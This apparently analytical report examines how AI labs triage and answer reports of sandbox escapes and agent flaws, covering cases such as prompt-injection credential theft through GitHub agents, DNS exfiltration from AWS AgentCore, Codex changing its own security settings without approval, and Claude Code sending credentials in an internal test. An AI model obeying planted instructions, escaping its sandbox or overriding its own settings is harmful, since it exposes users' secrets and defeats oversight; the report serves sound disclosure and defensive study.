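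Many programmes have responded by asking for more proof. GitHub's *Raising the bar* treats a report as incomplete if it argues that something "could lead to" harm without showing that it does. By that standard, every escape indicator is incomplete. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, the instructions for people who triage flaws in Google's open-source browser, goes further by advising them to skip the prose and look for code in reports that seem AI-written. They may close such a report without detailed analysis if it has neither a simple demonstration that looks workable nor a plausible record of a crash. One listed sign of AI writing is a long explanation of a flaw that could exist, with no actual example, and Joan's first report might have looked much like that.

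### What a demand for proof costs

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a triager would adopt such a rule and who loses by it. Suppose a lab receives 1,000 reports of possible sandbox escapes in a year, and ten describe real flaws. Checking a demonstration takes two hours, and investigating a report without one takes six.

| Evidence in the report | Real flaws | False alarms | Share real | Hours to check them all | Hours per real flaw found |
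|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent demonstration | 6 | 10 | 38% | 32 | 5 |
| Strong signs only | 3 | 97 | 3% | 600 | 200 |
| Weak signs only | 1 | 883 | 0.1% | 5,304 | 5,304 |

If the triager requires a demonstration, the team finds six of the ten flaws in 32 hours. Investigating reports with strong signs but no demonstration would take another 600 hours and find three more. A triager who closes all of these reports will be right 97 times out of 100, and the rule takes seconds to apply.

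The three researchers who found real flaws get the same reply as the 97 who sent false alarms. They may have no way to improve their evidence without acting on systems that belong to the lab. Their position also gets worse as false alarms increase. If AI tools triple the number of false alarms with strong signs, finding each of the three real flaws takes 588 hours instead of 200, even though the three researchers' reports haven't changed.

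Newcomers may not even be able to submit a report the usual way. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) describes how Node.js, an open-source software project, began requiring a minimum HackerOne score, based on a researcher's past reports, after it received over 30 reports in a month. Since February, new researchers without a score have had to contact the project's security team over Slack, a chat service. A filter like this probably removes many junk reports, but a person who stumbles on one real escape is quite likely to be a first-time reporter.

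A decision that makes sense for the triager may not make sense for the lab. At $100 an hour, each flaw behind the strong signs costs $20,000 to find. That is cheap if the flaw lets a stranger read customers' files, and OpenAI's top bounty of $172,000, with bonuses, suggests that it values the most serious flaws at far more than that. Wrongly closing a report can also do harm. Munro (2026) warns in *AI noise and the effect it's having on vulnerability disclosure programs* that researchers who can't get a programme's attention may sell the flaw or publish it before there is a fix. Munro, whose firm often reports flaws, finds that junior analysts at the platforms don't always recognise a serious one. He suggests giving researchers a direct route to the company, particularly if they don't want a bounty.

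The lab could also speed up its own checks. If its staff could test each of the 100 reports with strong signs against the lab's records in 15 minutes, they would need 25 hours, or about eight hours for each real flaw. That is almost as efficient as checking demonstrations, provided the records are good enough to show whether an escape happened. Checking records would work best for hosted sandboxes, where the lab has the records and the researcher has only a chat window. Asking for a demonstration is much more reasonable with a local sandbox, which researchers can test on their own computers.

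## Why do some researchers stop before demonstrating an escape?

A researcher who has found signs of a possible escape from a hosted sandbox has good reason to try it, because triagers accept a demonstration much more easily than signs alone. Some stop anyway, but very few have published their reasons. People who stop early have less to write about, and programme rules may keep their reports confidential.

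The closest statements to an answer come from two people who thought OpenAI's models had shown them other users' data. Uzonyi, whose report OpenAI closed and later paid for, had two theories about the cause and writes that he "did not conduct controlled, repeated testing" to choose between them. He doesn't give a reason, but more tests could have shown him more strangers' medical details. The other researcher, requilence, showed restraint in publishing, by releasing a warning that left out the method.

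Neither of them was trying to leave a sandbox, so most of what follows comes from programme rules and the law. These are evidence of what a researcher risks by continuing, but not of why any particular person stopped.

### Looking around inside ChatGPT's container

The best-known early exploration of a lab's hosted sandbox never reached the sandbox's boundary. Figueroa (2024) describes it in *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell*, a post for the bounty programme 0din. In May 2024 he asked ChatGPT to help rework some Python code, and it returned an error about a missing directory. He wondered whether the code was running on a real machine at OpenAI. He got ChatGPT to list the machine's files, found a folder of OpenAI's internal files, and spent hours looking through it. He also uploaded a small program, ran it and moved it to another folder.

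He also found that when he shared a conversation, a different account could open a file stored with it. He was able to get custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose, to reveal the instructions and files their makers had given them.

Figueroa thought he had found a bug worth up to $20,000 and went to OpenAI's Bugcrowd page to claim the bounty. There he read that running code inside the sandbox was out of scope, a rule that Willison quoted the same month. The published rule was enough for him to know that his finding didn't qualify, and he doesn't mention filing a report about the container afterwards or getting an answer from OpenAI.

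This is hard to call restraint, because he describes no flaw that would have let him out. He told other researchers that escaping would be "a severe bug" and that most of what they could do inside the sandbox was an intended feature. The shared file was probably the observation most worth reporting, since it involved access from one account to another. But the file's owner had chosen to share the conversation. Whether the owner realised that this would also share the file is a question about OpenAI's design and documentation.

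### Other people's data and machines

Anthropic requires researchers to supply a working proof of concept but forbids them from exploiting a flaw beyond what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists, and these rules can conflict. Researchers should avoid opening any data or messages stored on Anthropic's systems, may not keep copies, and must report whatever they see by accident. They may not attack any account except their own. When OpenAI launched its bounty in 2023, it similarly told researchers not to violate privacy, disrupt systems, destroy data or harm the user experience, according to SiliconANGLE.

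None of this forbids demonstrating an escape. A researcher testing a local sandbox can easily stay within the rules by changing one worthless file on their own laptop. But with a hosted sandbox, they may not know whether the machine outside belongs to the lab or to a cloud company, or whether it is also running other customers' sessions. A failed attempt could crash the machine for everyone using it.

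OpenAI's identification test helps a little, because a researcher can pass it and stop without opening any files. But by then the researcher has already run code outside the sandbox, so the test can help them decide when to stop after an escape but not whether to attempt one.

For hosted sandboxes, the strongest reason to stop before demonstrating an escape seems to be that it might harm people who never agreed to the test. A lab can't undo that harm by promising not to sue the researcher.

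Anthropic makes some allowance for researchers who stop early. It presumes good faith from researchers looking for a vulnerability "or any associated indicator of a vulnerability", which includes signs of a possible sandbox escape.

### What safe harbour covers

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. An escape from a hosted sandbox can look like that, because the user has permission to run code inside the sandbox but not outside it.

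The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for "good faith" security research, according to a CyberScoop article on a bounty platform's proposal for similar protection for AI research. This removed much of the risk of federal prosecution, but the policy is only guidance for federal prosecutors, so it doesn't bind states or other countries or stop a company from suing.

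A lab's safe harbour statement can fill part of that gap. HackerOne explains in its documentation that a company which adopts one treats good-faith research as authorised. The statement may also help the company distinguish research from a data breach under some privacy laws. That could matter to the researcher too, because a company that has to report a breach to a regulator probably has less freedom to handle the incident informally.

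Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules, but whether they have done so is left to Anthropic's "sole determination". A researcher who misjudges how much proof is "minimally required" might therefore lose this protection. The promise is also subject to Anthropic's own legal obligations. Researchers who make threats also forfeit protection, both at Anthropic and under OpenAI's 2023 rules.

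A lab also can't give permission on behalf of other companies. Its sandbox may run on rented machines or include someone else's software. For some tests in its safety programme, OpenAI requires researchers to follow third parties' terms of service as well as its own.

The framework CyberScoop described addresses part of this problem. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor alongside a 2022 standard for ordinary software. Companies that adopt the safe harbor promise not to take legal action and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also promise to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research, which Anthropic does not offer in its May rules. But the framework covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so it does not bind the third party.

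Losing an account is a more ordinary risk. A lab can suspend a user without going to court, and a researcher may depend on the same account for other work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour and a technical one, which would protect good-faith researchers from having their accounts suspended. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and other colleagues recommended that AI companies open broad programmes for reporting flaws, with legal protection for researchers. They also recommended standard report forms and shared rules of engagement, so that researchers would know in advance what conduct was acceptable.

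Anthropic requires researchers to create their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and label their traffic with their HackerOne name, which should help staff tell a registered tester from an attacker. It promises not to take legal action, but it doesn't promise to keep the account open. The exemptions in HackerOne's framework might cover a suspension, depending on which terms a company agrees to waive.

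Together, these promises protect researchers quite well if they test from their own accounts, on systems the lab owns, and stop early. Someone who has just left a hosted sandbox and doesn't know whose machine they are on has much less protection.

### Confidentiality and the danger of publishing a method

In 2025, the researcher requilence avoided Bugcrowd because its confidentiality terms seemed to forbid discussing the flaw even after OpenAI had fixed it. People familiar with OpenAI's programme replied that these were the platform's usual terms, and that in practice OpenAI was happy for researchers to publish after a fix.

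That November, OpenAI (2025) wrote something similar into its policy on CVEs. OpenAI asks reporters not to publicise a flaw while the company is fixing it, and says it will then agree a disclosure timeline with them. Anthropic also supports publication, but asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives them written confirmation.

Waiting to disclose details can be frustrating. After OpenAI paid Uzonyi and marked his report as resolved, it told him that its analysis was still in progress. Meanwhile, he could say only that he had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". His longer account has since appeared on Bugcrowd.

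Terms like these might well lead someone to avoid a programme, but they don't explain well why a researcher would stop before demonstrating an escape, because they apply equally to reports that include a demonstration.

The danger of publishing a working method is also mainly a reason to withhold details, since a researcher can demonstrate an escape privately and publish nothing. Creating a working attack still carries some risk because someone could steal it, and that risk is greater if the attack works against a machine many customers share.

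Withholding details protects users if a leak is real, but it also prevents readers from checking the claim. After waiting longer than the 45 days that some disclosure guidelines allow, requilence warned the public without giving exploit code or steps. The suspiciously round numbers in the supposed leak became public only after OpenAI had explained the bug. Someone who saw them earlier might have guessed that the model had made them up.

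### Two teams that went further

In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron got into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several OpenAI employees through OpenAI's public help forum. Their case is good evidence of how a lab responds when outsiders cross a boundary to prove they can, although they didn't break out of an AI sandbox.

The forum runs on Discourse, an open-source program, and the company behind Discourse hosts it. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) explain that they suspected the shared login system offered a route from the forum into other OpenAI services. On July 23 they began examining a copy of the forum software with help from Anthropic's Claude, and found a flaw in how it handled uploaded images. Two days later they used the flaw to take control of the live forum.

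The researchers filed a report with OpenAI a few hours afterwards and kept testing. That afternoon they used an employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code. They chose this to prove their access "without allowing ourselves to learn any sensitive information". They added the result to their report, contacted friends at OpenAI, and stopped all testing at about 15:30 UTC. OpenAI confirmed a fix about seven hours later. The researchers also reported the image flaw to Discourse, which published an advisory on July 28.

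On September 1, OpenAI paid the team $6,500 for the login flaw, but told them that it had explicitly excluded testing of the forum from its bounty programme. The Hacker News quotes OpenAI as saying that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". The payment therefore doesn't give other researchers permission to use the same methods.

The team may not have needed to enter the OpenAI employees' accounts. OpenAI had received the first report at least three and a half hours earlier, and it fixed the flaw after the team had entered the accounts. Access to internal code probably made the report more urgent, but OpenAI might have fixed the flaw just as quickly without that access. The team could have asked OpenAI before entering the accounts.

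The other team, from Cathedral, had a less friendly reception. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and businesses. In October 2026, Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* reported that the company's AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Washington Post, gives a fuller account.

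Cathedral ran its agents under Anthropic's bounty programme. Anthropic says the researchers spent several days trying to break into its own software and failed, then turned to commercial tools that it uses for sales and administration. Through these they reached meeting records, pay and job offer details, Slack conversations about advanced models, some business contacts and basic user account records. According to Anthropic, they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the models' weights.

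Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules, of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice for security research and kept its access to data to a minimum.

The Chinese summary doesn't identify the rule that Anthropic thinks Cathedral broke. Under Anthropic's May 2026 rules, researchers should avoid deliberately opening messages and data on the company's systems. Choosing to read pay details or Slack conversations would be hard to reconcile with that, even if Cathedral opened only a few. Keeping access to a minimum is a better defence under the separate rule against exploiting a flaw more than necessary. Only the two companies have the records that could settle whether Cathedral disclosed everything.

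Cathedral did find something important, though. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of Cognition, reviewed a draft of its report at the Post's invitation. 凤凰网 reports that he considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. By Anthropic's account, its monitoring flagged some of the intrusion before Cathedral came forward, and the company cut off access the same day.

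The best argument for demonstrating an escape is probably that a live test can show whether anyone notices an intruder. But a lab can learn the same thing by inviting testers in and agreeing on limits first. OpenAI invited Cathedral to help test its systems days after news of the dispute with Anthropic.

### Reporting before proving

One objection to stopping early is that the lab may ignore the report, and this does happen. The reviewer who closed Uzonyi's first report asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed a second, which the programme marked as a duplicate, and then a third with "URGENT" in the title. Eventually a broader internal review confirmed a technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". Uzonyi notes that the evidence hadn't changed in the meantime.

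Still, it's not clear that going further would have helped him or requilence. More testing helps if the researcher can observe the missing evidence, but it mainly adds to the risk if that evidence is in the lab's records, as it probably was in both cases.

A researcher can make an indicator harder to dismiss without acting on anyone else's system. Suppose Joan, the researcher from the earlier example, is using a hosted sandbox and finds a file that she thinks belongs to another customer. Without opening it, she records the time, her session and exactly what the machine returned, then sends this to the lab with a list of what she has and hasn't tried. She asks the staff to check their records or give her written permission for one specific next step.

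Parts of this already fit the rules. Anthropic provides an email address for people who are unsure whether their research is allowed, and it promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days. Researchers must label their traffic, so Anthropic's staff should be able to find Joan's session fairly easily.

A researcher who stops to ask permission might still get no bounty, and a hurried triager might close her report. But if the lab lets her demonstrate the escape, she no longer has to hope that it will later agree with her about what was necessary. If it refuses, she has at least reported the possible escape to people who can check it.

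### Testing on a copy

Joan can often avoid asking permission if she can get her own copy of the software. This is simple with a local sandbox, and she reproduced her first flaw that way on a spare laptop. Her tests there can't expose strangers' files, and she can restart the computer if it crashes. Her account is still at some risk, because the agent normally has to contact the lab's model, and she has to be careful about what she publishes.

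Nobody outside a lab can copy a whole hosted sandbox, but they can sometimes copy parts of it. The Hacktron team faced a similar limit in its work on the forum. The team had a copy of Discourse and could have demonstrated the image flaw on it without touching the live forum. That would have given Discourse's developers what they needed to start on a fix. But the login flaw was in a service that only OpenAI runs, so the team would have had to send OpenAI its theory and ask for help testing it.

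Researchers who test on a copy of a system can also reach the wrong conclusion. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, the image flaw existed because a package in the forum software lacked some security fixes. A researcher who had built a copy with a newer package would have missed the flaw in the live forum. Researchers may also find an attack that works on a copy but would fail on the lab's own system, because the lab may have protections that its users can't see. OpenAI had such controls outside ChatGPT's sandbox as early as 2023.

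The researcher should therefore claim only that a particular version of a component has a flaw, because that is all the copy can prove. The lab can quickly check whether it uses that version, and then whether its other protections would stop an attack. This is much easier for a triager than deciding whether a vague sign of an escape is real.

Labs could give researchers a separate replica of a hosted sandbox, with no customers on it, and then insist on a demonstration without encouraging anyone to attack a shared machine. The replica would have to include the hidden protections to be a fair test, and a lab might be reluctant to let outsiders study those.

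## What happens when a lab calls a reported bypass out of scope or intended?

A lab may reject a researcher's report even after confirming that the bypass works. It may decide that its bounty programme doesn't cover the bypass or that the product is supposed to behave that way.

### A Codex flaw that OpenAI reproduced and rejected

OpenAI rejected a report of the Codex bypass that the Zero Day Initiative later published as ZDI-26-305. Peter Girnus and Demeng Chen found that Codex didn't properly isolate the JavaScript it runs. An attacker could put malicious JavaScript in a code repository, and if someone then used Codex on that repository, the attacker's code could escape the sandbox and run with the user's own permissions. The Initiative scored the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10, according to vuln.today's *OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026).

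The Initiative's advisory gives these dates, all in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | The Initiative reports the flaw to OpenAI |
| February 25 | OpenAI acknowledges the report |
| March 5 | OpenAI asks for technical clarification |
| March 9 | The Initiative sends more details |
| April 6 | OpenAI says it has reproduced the behaviour |
| April 13 | OpenAI rejects the report as out of scope for its bug bounty; the Initiative replies that it takes no bounties and asks for a fix date; OpenAI answers that the flaw isn't in the default Codex product surface |
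| April 17 | The Initiative tells OpenAI that it intends to publish the flaw as unpatched |
| April 28 | The Initiative publishes, 63 days after its report |

OpenAI's first answer, on April 13, settled whether the flaw qualified for a reward, which the Initiative hadn't asked. Whether a flaw earns a reward and whether it gets fixed depend on different facts. A lab can sensibly leave unfinished features out of its bounty if it expects to rewrite them. Whether to fix a flaw depends on how many people it exposes, how badly it could hurt them, and how much work the repair would take. The lab also has to decide whether to warn users, which depends mostly on whether they can protect themselves.

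The second answer was more relevant, because a flaw outside the default product probably affects fewer people. But OpenAI still didn't tell the Initiative whether it would fix the flaw.

Codex users would also have benefited from knowing this. If the flaw affected only people who had turned on a setting, those people could have turned it off, and everyone else would have known they weren't affected. OpenAI seems to have told only the Initiative, which advised restricting use of the product. That advice is little help to programmers who depend on it.

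The advisory doesn't name the component. At the time, Codex had an experimental JavaScript tool that stayed off until the user enabled it (Vaughan, 2026, *The Codex CLI JavaScript REPL*). That fits OpenAI's description, but the connection is a guess. Release notes copied by changelogs-info show that OpenAI promoted the tool to experimental status on February 26, two days after the Initiative's report. OpenAI hadn't yet reproduced the flaw, so if the flaw was in this tool, the people who promoted it may not have known.

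It's not clear whether OpenAI ever fixed the flaw, and it doesn't appear to have commented on it publicly. beagleworks' *OpenAI Codex CHANGELOG Viewer* reproduces the release notes for several versions from around the time of the advisory, and none of the entries identifies this flaw. One entry describes a change to how the JavaScript tool handles images, so OpenAI was still maintaining the tool. It may have fixed the flaw without announcing it, then or later.

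### Bounties without advisories

In the same month, news came out that three vendors had done the opposite, paying for reports but giving the public little warning. The reports came from Aonan Guan, who had also reported the bypass of Claude Code's network limits that Anthropic marked as a duplicate. This time he was studying agents that work inside GitHub, where many programmers keep their code.

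These agents read text that strangers can write, such as the title of a proposed change, and run where a project keeps its passwords and access keys. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) reports that he and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University got three agents to reveal the keys by planting instructions in such text.

| Agent | Bounty | Vendor's reply | What the vendor changed |
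|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Critical, but the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | $500 | A "previously identified architectural limitation" | Announced no repair, but was exploring further restrictions |

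Anthropic's payment to Guan shows that a flaw can be rated severe and still earn a small reward. Guan reported the flaw in October 2025 and, when Anthropic asked, showed that he could use it to steal more sensitive data. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that in November the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic pays the same sum for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. If the same rule applied in November, the $100 was for the new warning rather than for the flaw.

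GitHub first closed Guan's report as informative, telling him that the issue was known and that staff couldn't reproduce it. He then used the agent's code to show that GitHub had built a filter to stop this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him, saying the report had "sparked some great internal discussions".

In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said that Google's repair gave the agent new instructions but left it with the same tools. He thought his attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with some changes, although he hadn't attempted a full bypass of that repair.

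When Lyons's story appeared on April 15, none of the three vendors had published an advisory, assigned a CVE or answered her questions. Guan told her he knew that some users had pinned their projects to a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory they might never learn it was vulnerable. This is a serious problem for tools that users install and update in each project, but it matters less for Copilot Agent, which runs on GitHub's own machines.

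Anthropic did warn people who read its documentation, but someone who installed the tool months earlier has little reason to read it again.

The vendors can't easily argue that prompt injection never merits a CVE, because a later Anthropic flaw that involved it received one. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* covers that flaw and others presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. An attacker could exploit them with a single malicious GitHub post. All three vendors released mitigations.

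### How Amazon redescribed its sandbox

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out a hosted sandbox called AgentCore Code Interpreter to companies that build agents. Customers can choose how much network access it gets. AWS advertised one setting, Sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

*AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), by the security company BeyondTrust, describes a gap in the sandbox's isolation. Code running in it could still send DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses. An attacker who got malicious code into the sandbox could use these queries to control it from outside and steal any data it had permission to read. BeyondTrust could demonstrate this without endangering anyone because it used a sandbox it had rented and filled with invented customer records.

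BeyondTrust reported the flaw on September 1, 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, received it in October and confirmed the impact. It deployed a fix on November 1, but by November 17 it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and said it was working on a more robust one. On December 23 it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead of fixing the flaw. A week later it gave the researcher, Kinnaird McQuade, a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop and scored the flaw 7.5 out of 10.

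AWS said in its public statement that its services were "operating as expected". Sandbox mode needed address lookups to reach S3, Amazon's file storage service, and customers who wanted complete isolation could choose another mode that took more work to set up. AWS now promised only "limited external network access" in its documentation.

AWS gave a real technical reason, and a company may well discover that a repair breaks something customers need. But AWS had promised the opposite behaviour and tried to repair the flaw before calling it normal, so the behaviour was hardly intended in the sense of being planned and explained to customers.

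The new wording helped anyone choosing a mode after December. Companies that had already chosen Sandbox mode had built their systems relying on the old promise of complete isolation, and editing a web page doesn't notify them that the promise has changed.

BeyondTrust published its findings and demonstration code on March 16, 2026. AWS closed the channel after all on April 15. The publicity probably hurried AWS, although it might have been working on the more robust fix all along. But publishing the code also gave attackers a ready-made tool for exploiting the flaw during the 30 days before AWS fixed it.

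### Similar reports, different answers

In early 2026, Cymulate, which sells security testing, told three vendors about ways for code to escape their local sandboxes and reach the user's computer. Most involved changing settings that the coding agent would later load. *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber) records how each vendor responded.

Anthropic received its report on January 5, triaged it the next day and shipped a fix on January 21. It paid a bounty, and the flaw received a CVE on February 6. Google acknowledged its report on January 7, but when Cymulate published on April 7, Google had not fixed the flaws or told Cymulate what it had decided.

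OpenAI received its report through Bugcrowd on February 16 and closed it as informational on February 24, the day the Zero Day Initiative submitted its own report of a Codex flaw. OpenAI's reasons were that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings needed the user's approval.

Cymulate objected the same day. Its researchers argued that the flaw was that Codex let the agent change its own security settings, and that prompt injection was only one way to exploit it. They also said their video showed Codex making the change without asking for approval, in a project that didn't yet have a settings folder. New projects normally don't have one. OpenAI didn't reply, and on March 19 Bugcrowd confirmed that the decision stood.

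Cymulate seems to be right on the first point, since a sandbox should contain an agent even when an attacker has misled it. OpenAI could have settled the second point, a question of fact, by watching the video or creating an empty project.

OpenAI may have fixed part of the problem later. In May, the Codex release notes listed a fix for "dangerous project config keys", meaning risky settings stored with a project, but the notes don't connect it to Cymulate's report.

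The comparison is a little unfair to Google and OpenAI, because the three reports described different flaws. Claude Code already protected the settings file except when it didn't exist yet, so Anthropic could easily see the gap as a bug. Google had to assess several problems at once. A vendor's response can also vary between reports. In July, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* described similar findings by Pillar Security about four products, including Codex and two from Google. Three vendors had patched their flaws, while Google had downgraded its two.

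### Has the user moved the boundary?

The vendors' best argument is that a user who tells a coding agent to trust a folder, or switches on an option, has consented to a new boundary, so an action inside it isn't an escape. If labs treated every consequence of such a choice as a vulnerability, they would have to remove the options or pay people for describing them. They would also find it hard to release early versions of their products.

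Some of the cases above involve choices like this. By default, GitHub withholds a project's keys from automatic jobs that strangers trigger by proposing changes from their own copies of the code. Guan acknowledges that some projects have loosened this protection. The maintainers of those projects are partly responsible for the consequences.

But the argument works only if the user could have known what the choice would allow. Someone who switches on an option labelled only as a new JavaScript tool has agreed to try the tool, and will probably assume the sandbox still applies to it.

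OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes experimental features as unstable and tells people to use them at their own risk. It presents labels such as "experimental" as a guide to how reliable a feature is, what might change and how much support to expect. A user who read this would expect bugs and perhaps slow repairs, but would have less reason to expect the feature to let code out of a sandbox that was still switched on.

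The manual also says the local sandbox reduces the risk of unwanted changes outside the workspace, and advises people to loosen permissions only for trusted repositories or when a specific task clearly needs it. Many readers would take this to mean they can open a less trusted repository if they keep permissions tight. The Initiative's flaw harmed those people if they had also turned on the component. The manual is undated, so users in February may have seen different wording.

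OpenAI doesn't always treat opening a stranger's files as the user's own risk. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw that Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs found for Pwn2Own, the Initiative's hacking contest. It let an attacker run code on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious folder in Codex. The Initiative reported the flaw on June 2, and by September 10 OpenAI had fixed it and it had a CVE. So the need for a victim to open the wrong folder can't be what ruled out the February report. OpenAI may have treated the two reports differently because the component was optional, or because a public contest attracted more attention.

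Anthropic's review agent looks for security problems in proposed changes, a check that a project would most want on changes from strangers. After Guan's report, Anthropic warned in its documentation that the agent "should only be used to review trusted PRs", meaning proposed changes from people the project already trusts. A maintainer who ignores that warning has accepted the risk, but one who installed the agent before Anthropic added the warning had not knowingly done so.

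The consent argument is weakest for Copilot. The victim chose to assign a task to the agent, but GitHub's page hid the attacker's instructions and showed only a harmless request. GitHub had also built three layers of protection against key theft, and Guan got past all of them. Calling the result a known limitation may be accurate, but the user hadn't agreed to it.

Approval prompts can fail in the same way. Hyrax's *AI Coding Agent Sandbox Escapes* (2026) describes a flaw in six coding assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity, that the security company Wiz disclosed in July 2026. The agent appeared to be working inside the user's folder while it was changing something outside it, and the confirmation prompt didn't show the difference. A user who clicked "approve" had agreed to the change shown in the prompt, so the vendor can't treat that click as permission for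 a different one.

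## What happens when a report is closed as a duplicate or as informative?

A lab can accept that a report is accurate and still close it without paying anyone or telling users. It marks the report as a duplicate if it already knew about the flaw, and as informative if it sees nothing it needs to fix. In 2026, Anthropic closed a report about Claude Code's sandbox as a duplicate and another about Claude Cowork's as informative.

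The Claude Code case concerns the sandbox's network limits. Users can list the sites that the agent's commands may contact, and the sandbox should block all others. An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why such limits matter. A researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings, such as a block on outside connections, would have helped, because the instruction came from the user and looked normal.

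From its general release on October 20, 2025, the sandbox had two flaws that could stop it from enforcing the list. Anthropic fixed one in November 2025 and the other in March 2026.

### A CVE for the library but not for Claude Code

On November 18, a GitHub user called bendrucker reported the November flaw in the public repository for sandbox-runtime, the code library that Claude Code uses for its sandbox. Three days later, Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported it through HackerOne with a video demonstrating it in Claude Code. Anthropic fixed the library on November 24 and Claude Code on November 26.

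Accounts differ on who found the flaw. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, credits Guan with both flaws, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* attributes the November one to a different researcher. The official advisory, which appears in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), thanks only bendrucker. Guan says he found the flaw independently, and he includes bendrucker's earlier post in his timeline, so the accounts may not conflict. It seems that bendrucker was first and that Guan then showed the flaw's effect on Claude Code.

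Claude Code's users were unlikely to learn about that effect from Anthropic. According to Guan, the release notes for the repaired version described a networking fix and didn't mention security. The CVE, made public on December 4, names only the library. Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code, but Anthropic refused, saying, "The root cause is in the library."

That is a reasonable argument about numbering, because a CVE identifies a flaw and several products can contain the same faulty code. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic said nothing to Claude Code's users, since it could have kept the single CVE and mentioned Claude Code in the advisory. SecurityWeek reported Guan's complaint that the CVE was for "a library most Claude Code users do not know exists by name".

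Anyone who did find the CVE might well have ignored it, because OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 1.8 out of 10. The score is based on an attacker who already has high privileges on the user's computer and could learn only a little confidential information.

Those assumptions fit Claude Code badly, because an attacker may only need a prompt injection and the agent often works close to passwords and source code. They might suit the library on its own, since its makers can't know what other people will run in it. Guan thought the score understated the risk to people who had relied on the documented limits. Amazon gave 7.5 to the gap in its own sandbox's network isolation, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the products and the failures differ.

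### A duplicate of Anthropic's own finding

Guan reported the March flaw on April 3, 2026, and published his account of it on May 20. He and Anthropic agree on most of the facts:

| | Anthropic's account | Guan's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who was first | Its security team found and fixed the flaw before Guan's report | Accepts Anthropic's timeline |
| Repair | A public code change on March 27, then Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31 | Claude Code 2.1.90, in April |
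| Status of the report | Duplicate of an internal finding | "That is not the core issue" |
| Notice to users | "Anyone can view" the code change | No CVE, advisory or release note |

The public code change is good evidence that Anthropic closed the report correctly, because it dates from a week before Guan's report. Guan could look it up, but a researcher who reports a flaw in a hosted sandbox usually has no such record and has to take the lab's word that its staff already knew about the flaw.

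If Anthropic is right about which version contained the fix, people who installed version 2.1.88 were safe, but if Guan is right, they were still exposed until they installed 2.1.90. Guan may have tested 2.1.90 but not 2.1.88. In an advisory, Anthropic would have had to state publicly which version fixed the problem, and Guan could have challenged it.

Guan advised people with affected settings who had kept credentials on the same machine to "treat that window as a potential exfiltration event," meaning that someone might have stolen their data at any time in about five and a half months. This is cautious advice, as neither Lyons nor SecurityWeek reports an actual theft, and an attacker would first have needed to get code running inside the sandbox, probably through prompt injection. But users could only follow the advice after May 20, which was 50 days after Anthropic shipped its fix.

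The March flaw had no CVE. With one, news of it would probably have spread further and sooner, because security agencies and databases copy CVE records. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has an entry for the November flaw, *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), with the same publication date as the advisory. Thailand's national response team warned about the March flaw on May 21, the day after Guan published, in ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026).

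### An escape from Claude Cowork

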